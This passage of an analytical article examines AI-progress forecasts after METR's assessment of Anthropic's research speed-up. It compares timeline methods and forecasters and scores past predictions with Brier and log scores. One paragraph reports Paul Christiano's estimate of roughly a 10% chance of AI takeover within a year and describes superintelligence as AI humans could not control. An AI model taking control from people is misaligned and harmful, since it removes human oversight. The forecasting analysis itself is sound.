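| Are publicly released models improving faster on a named index than in a stated past period? | Epoch AI, or anyone with the public scores |
| Are Anthropic's internal models improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before? | METR, if the question accepts its central estimate |
| Are they improving at least twice as fast? | No one, except by naming an arbitrary method in advance |
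| Has Anthropic met its own policy threshold? | Anthropic, which has said yes |
| Has Google's progress accelerated? | Google only |
| Does a particular AI model speed up a fixed research task? | Anyone who can pay for a randomised experiment |
| How much of a company's acceleration did AI cause? | No one |

The questions about an index will get harder to resolve. Bot Mutiny reports that models are reaching the top scores on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. On 20 November, METR published further tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

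The last question in the table matters most to anyone forecasting a feedback loop, and a company could make progress on it with few resources. When a new internal model is ready, the company could give it to a random half of its research teams a month before the others and compare what the two halves achieve. The result would be noisy, because there are few teams and they share chips and ideas, and it would cover only one new model, not AI as a whole. But it would measure cause and effect, which trend lines and staff polls cannot do. An evaluator such as METR could check the result and publish the ratio between the two halves' results without revealing what the teams were working on.

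## Forecasts built from measured trends

The AI Futures Project, the small group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used METR's assessment of Anthropic to forecast when AI will take over AI research. In their update of 10 November 2026, published five days after the assessment, Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which they call TED-AI, will arrive before 2028.

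In August, the group had expected much later dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give it up. The median forecasts were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. SAR should normally come later because it requires good research judgement as well as coding ability. By November, all three expected SAR in 2027.

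### From a speed-up to a date

The team converted METR's findings into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI, and used several methods to estimate when SAR would follow.

| Method | Date for SAR | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research judgement | July or September 2027 | AI's judgement keeps improving at its recent rate |
| Extrapolating self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Staff can estimate their own uplift, and it grows exponentially |
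| Extrapolating automation levels | Late 2027 | The remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones |
| Extrapolating uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | How much AI was already helping a year ago |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | Better software speeds up its own improvement |
| Simulation filtered to match 1.7x | February 2027 | The simulation reaches 1.7x for the right reasons |

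The first method forecasts when AI will beat the best human researchers at research judgement, or "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Suppose AI must gain ten points on some scale to beat them. That would take ten months at one point a month, and twenty at half that rate. A recent doubling in the pace of progress therefore brings the date much closer, even if progress never speeds up again. The forecast also depends on where AI stands today on the human scale, which is hard to determine even after TasteVal, because its testers supplied the research problems.

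In its August forecast for coding, the group extrapolated labour uplift. The team subtracts 1 from the uplift, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for the automated coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The date would be November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, or May 2029 with a current uplift of only 1.2x, the top of the range the team took from METR's second trial of developers.

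The five-month doubling time is only loosely based on a measurement. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The team lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

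The team argues that overestimates by staff hardly affect the doubling time unless the bias has been growing. This is true if staff exaggerate the remainder (the part of their speed above 1x) by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their whole speed by a constant factor. If everyone's true speed were two thirds of what they reported, roughly as in METR's first trial, the 1.25x would have been 0.83x. The remainder would then have started below zero and had no doubling time.

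Forecasts extrapolated from automation levels depend on the assumed shape of the curve. The share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in about November 2027, close to the team's date. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near the top, would reach 99% by about April 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and in either case the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first quarter of the work.

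The fourth method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team infers that each additional point on the index has recently multiplied AI's contribution to software research by a larger factor than before, and it extrapolates that increase linearly. This gives a date of December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, and July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help twelve months ago. The date is earlier in the second case because less help in the past implies faster growth since then. For example, if AI multiplies software research by four today and the index has risen 29 points in a year, then each point added an average of about 4.9% starting from no uplift, or about 2.4% starting from 2x.

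Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements can sustain an intelligence explosion without more chips, which requires the returns parameter r to stay above 1. Because the forecast depends on this condition, it can't be used to judge whether the condition will hold.

### Filtering a simulation

The AI Futures Model simulates three stages of progress in which AI automates coding, then research judgement, and then improves itself with little human help. Each run draws values for the uncertain parameters, such as how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and then steps forward through time, with better AI speeding up research at each step. Each author sets their own ranges for the parameters, so each gets a different distribution of dates.

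To account for METR's findings, the team kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In half of these runs, SAR arrives by February 2027. This is earlier than a straight-line extrapolation would give, because the selected runs usually start with better AI research judgement (in the median case, it matches a median researcher's by September 2026) and because automation keeps speeding up progress.

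When the team also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later. This was because runs selected only for reaching 1.7x in November had typically climbed more steeply over the summer. The dates are therefore sensitive to an estimate for May that METR's assessment did not directly measure.

Few runs pass the filter. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive on the team, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November. The February date comes from the few runs that pass, which have extreme values for one or more parameters.

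### What the surprise says about the new forecasts

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both their parameter values and the model's structure. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates concerns the effect of AI that falls just short of the automated coder, the threshold at which a company could do without its engineers. AI might speed up research a great deal before reaching that threshold.

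Events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so one surprise doesn't refute the model, but it should lower confidence in the model. Suppose a reader was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 30% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, the reader should be only about 55% sure.

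Filtering keeps the model unchanged and assumes that the real world is one of its rare fast runs. If the model instead leaves out something that made progress faster, the selected runs reached 1.7x for reasons that differ from the real ones, and they predict later progress poorly.

The measurement could also be wrong. At the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, AI's part of the speed-up would be about 1.2x, the same as the team's figure for May.

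In August, the team had three ways to set the requirement for an automated coder: time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the team considered "a somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. This agreement didn't make the forecast robust, because all three fed into the same model and relied on the same people's judgement. Most of the November methods also share evidence, either METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures, so their agreement on 2027 only weakly supports that date.

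The old forecast was too slow, so moving the dates earlier is reasonable. But because the error is unexplained, there is also reason to widen the range of dates to include some well after 2027. The team's own estimate of 35–65% for TED-AI leaves plenty of room for those later dates.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both later and earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for an automated coder later moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon data. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimates that time horizons double every four months,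 so that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

### Different people, different milestones

Several other people published or revised forecasts in November, and headline writers tended to treat their dates as predictions of the same event. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

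Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, was speaking privately when he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He used "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He separately estimated a roughly 10% chance of an AI takeover within the year.

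The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He uses that term for AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, a much lower bar than beating the best experts.

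Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, though he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

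| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers (SAR) | More likely than not in 2027* |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028* |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years |
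| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year* |
| Jurkovic | Superintelligence | Median perhaps early 2028* |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

\* If nobody deliberately slows development.

Averaging these dates would make no sense, because someone could agree with Legg about Minimal AGI and still think SAR unlikely before 2035. But Christiano's one in three and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% are both about AI far beyond human ability by around the end of 2027, and they are closer than the tone of the two documents suggests.

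Because these forecasts assume no slowdown, the overall probability also depends on how likely a slowdown is. If someone gives SAR a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 42%. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI well have a much better record on technical progress than on politics, so the 30% may be less reliable than the 60%.

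### Those who expect a slower path

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

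They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep improving itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips and non-synthetic data, until a decade of progress takes about six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin. He gives it a 10–20% chance of happening before 2029, though his median date for full automation is 2040. Both men said the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, because even a 20% chance would justify serious preparation.

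Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with what others inferred from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings are not evidence of how quickly SAR would lead to TED-AI. Expertise in other fields may require data that an AI researcher can't produce by thinking harder. This objection applies to the 35–65% figure but not to the forecast for SAR.

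He also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up overall progress by 1.24x, even if AI's contribution stayed the same.

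Tadepalli then tests the claims about labour uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing frontier AI. He doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would have given up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute to keep AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which would multiply the overall pace by only 1.10 to 1.12.

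OpenAI's question is a better test than asking people to estimate a multiple, but it compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.3 times as fast, the total uplift would be about 1.7x. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger than the survey implies. Even so, multiplying the effect of extra experimental compute by his upper figure for AI gives only 1.24 × 1.12, or about 1.4x. That matches METR's estimate when it included other developers' models, but leaves much of the 1.9x unexplained.

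Tadepalli's other evidence is Google's recovery. By November its public models were competitive with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, after being well behind six months earlier. If AI's help with research decided who was ahead, the companies with the best internal models should have increased their lead. Tadepalli accepts that those companies may still be ahead internally, and Google could also have caught up by using more compute, so its recovery is weak evidence about how much AI speeds up research.

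### When a hundred forecasts count as two

Many people moved their forecasts towards earlier dates within a few weeks. Their agreement would be strong evidence if each person had reached their view separately, because averaging tends to cancel out independent errors but not shared ones.

If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, their average is as accurate as the average of about 2 independent forecasts.

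Forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 when half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, such as reliance on the same report. If each forecast is typically off by two years, the average of 100 independent forecasts would be off by about 0.2 years, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would be off by about 1.4 years. Adding more forecasters hardly helps at that correlation, because ten are already equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than 2.

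Nobody has measured the correlation among the November forecasts, but if it were 0.2, they would be equivalent to 4.8 independent forecasts. The forecasters clearly draw heavily on shared sources and on one another. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source. Jurkovic calls it substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Patel cites it first and thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's update, for help with his essay. Häggström (2026) had begun to shorten his timelines the week before, and in *Timelines are getting crazy short* he treats Christiano's interview as a further reason to do so.

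A reader who has already taken METR's report into account should therefore not change their forecast again just because Patel or Jurkovic changed theirs. Their forecasts show that other informed people interpret the report in roughly the same way, which makes a simple misreading less likely. But they saw only the published part, so they could all be wrong if the redacted evidence would have led them to a different conclusion.

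Each forecaster's knowledge beyond the report deserves more weight. The AI Futures Project had Anthropic's data on automation levels and a model that others can inspect. Christiano may know more about OpenAI than outsiders do, though he wasn't speaking for the company. Erdil and Legg are both at Google DeepMind but gave quite different forecasts, about different milestones. Mowshowitz thinks the companies' earlier statements should have persuaded people months ago, and asks what they had expected METR to find.

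Patel cites the most varied additional evidence. The 10% of OpenAI researchers who used AI most spent about $1,000 a day on internal coding agents at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August. This spending measures how much they used AI, not what they achieved with it. His main argument comes from mathematics, where AI struggled with high-school competitions in 2024 and solved a Millennium Problem in 88 hours in 2026.

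He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask profound new questions in mathematics, but thinks this matters less for AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work. A researcher friend of his believes people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas, the kind of recombination AI does well. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable for small experiments with quick results. It is weaker for large ones, because a computer can check a finished proof with little compute, while a company may need weeks of scarce compute to find out whether a new training method works.

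## Scoring past forecasts

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Formally validating the result could take several years, but Todd already thinks his forecast was far too low. If the solution holds up, scoring rules can measure how badly he did compared with other forecasters.

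### Two ways to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Todd's score is (1 − 0.07)², or 0.865. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Todd's score is ln 0.07, or −2.66. A perfect forecast again scores 0, but the score has no lower limit, and a forecaster who was certain of the wrong answer gets minus infinity.

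| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.865 | −2.66 | 0.005 | −0.07 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 7% can expect a Brier score of 0.065 from saying so, and a worse 0.118 from saying 30%. The rules differ most near zero. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 0.1% instead of 1% does only 0.02 worse on the Brier score but 2.3 worse on the log score. That makes the log score more useful for unlikely events with huge consequences. Metaculus bases its score on the log score, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

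Neither score shows whether Todd is well calibrated. If he is, events to which he gives 7% should happen about one time in 14, and this may have been one of those times. The event was 4.3 times as likely under a 30% forecast as under a 7% forecast, so a reader who had found the two equally credible should now be 81% confident in the higher one. Testing calibration takes many forecasts about separate events. If a forecaster gave 7% to each of 100 unrelated events, about seven should happen, and more than a dozen would suggest that the forecaster's probabilities were too low.

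### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts until the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In September 2025, the organisers scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

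| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

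Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They don't underestimate new technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. This is a reason for caution about preferring expert judgement to trend extrapolation. However, extending the current trend can never predict a change in that trend, so the rule's good record is little help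 in forecasting an acceleration.

The participants also seem to have underestimated how fast the drivers of AI progress would grow. Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, compared their forecasts with estimates that Epoch AI had made in 2023. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to grow by 6–11% a year and the experts expected 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. For algorithms, the superforecasters expected efficiency to improve by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 a year, while Epoch AI's range was 1.6 to 4.5. This comparison doesn't test the forecasts against outcomes, because Epoch AI was extending past trends. Epoch AI also had research that didn't exist in October 2022, and the tournament's question about algorithms covered only image recognition.

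### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress to the end of 2025. It ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its benchmark questions were meant to track progress towards automating AI R&D. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with the outcomes.

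| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
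| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents mostly came from the AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their benchmark forecasts were good overall, but even this group underestimated revenue by nearly half.

RE-Bench is the closest of the five benchmarks to AI research. It consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the code the AI starts with and 1 matches a human expert's solution. The forecast of 1.1 almost exactly matched the outcome of 1.13, but that outcome is uncertain because it is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which nobody tested, might have scored higher.

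The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a reported score of about 24%. The median respondent before the announcement had expected a lower score than that by the end of 2025, and the median respondent afterwards expected too high a score. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median of 40%.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench, but only 58% of those for revenue. The average across the seven measures was 77%, close to the ideal of 80%. The 906 ranges covered just seven outcomes, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than forecasts of 906 different outcomes would be.

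Respondents also forecast the risk levels that OpenAI would report for its models. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that OpenAI would report a rise from low to medium in "model autonomy" risk, which included a model's ability to improve itself. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise in cybersecurity risk and 30% for a rise in biological and similar risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave the biological question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question, the average is 0.14, which is better than answering 50% every time.

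### What LEAP and the researcher survey expected

Several LEAP forecasts for 2026 and later were already too low by autumn 2026. The table also includes a question from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, with the median answer Todd reports.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Problem in about 2054 | Apparent solution in September 2026 |
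| LEAP experts, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium Problem, or substantially helps to, by 2040 | Apparent solution in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026, 33% in 2030 | At least 33%, around the end of 2025 |
| Todd, for LEAP | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
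| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same, 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |

Sources disagree about scores on LiveCodeBench Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute gives GPT-5.2's score as 33% and describes it as a lower bound on the final answer. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. If both used the set of 15 problems that a reader mentioned, the models solved five and eight problems, so a different model or a better run of GPT-5.2 could explain the difference. Both scores are more than twice the experts' forecast for 2026 and at least equal to their forecast for 2030.

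Large errors were less likely in the time-horizon forecasts, because panellists made them with only eight months of the year left. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR added a preview of Claude Mythos to its results before the survey closed, and this produced most of the growth that the median expert expected. The final value could still change until 31 December.

In mathematics, researchers were off by almost 28 years. The experts in the white paper by Murphy and colleagues did much better if only the probability is scored, since giving 60% to an event that happened earns a Brier score of 0.16. But a score for "by 2040" doesn't reflect how early the event came. A 60% chance over the 15 years to 2040 is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, so someone who reasoned that way would have been nearly as surprised as Todd in 2026.

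The wording of the questions mattered too. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* stood at 27% with 117 traders, who asked how much human help would be allowed. The title gave a deadline of 2028, but the market was due to close at the end of 2027. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. That question requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so the September result doesn't settle it yet. It can be hard to judge whether AI worked independently. AI solved the Jacobian conjecture in July, but the mathematician involved, Levent Alpöge, had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem (Fortune, 2026).

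### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked its numerical predictions and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between about August 2027 and November 2028. Both calculations assume that the percentage stays the same, so neither is a forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay progress further unless AI made up for it.

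Individual results also varied widely around the 65% average. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's boost to software research was also behind schedule, mainly because the two had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. In February, they got 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, so the choice of method changed the result as much as five months of new data did.

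They graded their own work, but others can check it in the published spreadsheet. Todd points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely rather than a median forecast, which can be much later.

Company leaders also predicted advances too early, but Todd thinks they were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and counted only one as correct. Those it counted as misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

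This is a tiny sample from a site that picks "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than average. The site also uses AI models to check its verdicts. Amodei's miss fits Todd's rule fairly well if Amodei meant Anthropic's own code, since AI was writing over 80% of it by May 2026. Musk's miss doesn't fit, because AI still isn't better than every human at everything a year after his deadline.

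Cautious forecasts have been most accurate on jobs and economic growth. Todd, like most forecasters, expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, and there has been no large effect on employment or output. In an older example, Geoffrey Hinton advised in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The ledger lists his forecast as a miss, although Hinton was predicting how well AI would read scans, and the rise only shows that hospitals kept hiring radiologists.

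However, "no large effect yet" is an easy forecast to get right over two years, and it was wrong for some economic measures. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

### Todd's ranking

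In October 2026, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. He thought AI experts had done better but had still expected slower progress than occurred, and that company leaders had come close. He judged his own forecasts better than most, though they also underestimated progress.

Todd is judging his own forecasts alongside other people's, so he has a stake in the result. He is open about his misses, including the 7%, and reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his ranges while two were much too slow. If the ranges were LEAP's usual ones, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, three out of five is about what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. It is more telling that both misses were in the same direction, though two misses are limited evidence.

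His timing also favours people who expected fast progress. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones in 2028, and five arrive in 2026 and five in 2030. Someone who checks at the end of 2026 will find five forecasts that were too slow and none that were too fast. The same is true of the forecasts for 2030, 2040 and 2054 in the table above, because by 2026 events could only have shown them to be too slow. Todd forecast that the leading companies would reach a revenue rate of $225 billion at the end of 2026. He says this may end up too high, but he can't count it as a miss until the year is over.

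The AI Digest survey avoids this problem because all its deadlines had passed. Its median respondent was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These results still lean towards underestimation, but much less than Todd's examples do.

Other scorings support parts of his ranking. On the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, experts assigned more than twice as much probability to the actual outcomes as superforecasters did. A comment under *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's earlier article, says that superforecasters' forecasts of computing power were very wrong, which fits Hadshar's comparison. But in LEAP's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected faster progress on time horizons than experts did. If time horizons keep growing quickly, superforecasters will have been more accurate on that question.

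Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged AI Impacts' 2016 survey much more positively. It considered 32 milestones and found it hard to avoid concluding that the researchers had got the speed of progress "just right". This verdict deserves more weight than one based on a single mathematics question that became interesting because AI had solved it. But the two verdicts cover different years, and researchers who judged the pace well up to 2023 may have missed the faster progress that began in 2024.

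Todd's claim that most forecasters underestimated AI's technical progress since early 2025 therefore holds up well. His ranking of the groups is less certain, because they didn't all answer the same questions. Wilson couldn't tell whether professional forecasters or bots were better in the summer of 2026, even from a contest designed to compare them.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over?

Hardly any of the resolved questions were about how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project has the most relevant record, and it has erred in both directions. In February 2026 the project found that AI's boost to research was behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. By November the boost had reached a level that had less than a 4% chance under the project's August model.

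There is still a reasonable case that people who underestimated benchmark scores will also underestimate research acceleration. The same models do both kinds of work, and more computing power and better algorithms make them better at both. Epoch AI found that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey were strongly correlated, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying ability. Someone who underestimates that ability will probably also underestimate how well AI can do research.

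How far the errors carry over to forecasts of AI research speeding up depends on why people made them. Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster could easily make the same mistake about acceleration when predicting the pace of AI research. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as much smaller than one from 10% to 20%, though both are doublings and take about the same amount of progress. Correcting this second mistake improves forecasts of test scores but doesn't help predict whether research will speed up.

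Benchmarks also leave out much of what could slow research down. By the end of 2025, the best RE-Bench score exceeded that of the human reference solution. But the benchmark's problems are well defined and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. In METR's 2025 trial, experts overestimated AI's usefulness in real work, while other forecasters were underestimating its benchmark scores.

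An analysis that Open Philanthropy published found the same split in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI research needs both capable models and plenty of compute, so the error about benchmarks would make a forecast of its speed too low, while the error about computing power would make it too high. Hadshar's comparison suggests that forecasters expected too little spending on training runs, so their errors about inputs don't all go in the same direction.

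Two studies tested more directly whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

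Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. It cites Lifland and Ege Erdil, who had very different timelines at least partly for this reason. More benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

Hadshar found a similar gap within the forecasts of the same people. She put the tournament forecasters' expectations about spending and algorithms into a model by Epoch AI. With the superforecasters' figures, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, meaning AI that raises the world's output by more than 15% in a year. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but they didn't calculate their long-term forecasts from their short-term ones in this way, so correcting the short-term ones might not change the long-term ones.

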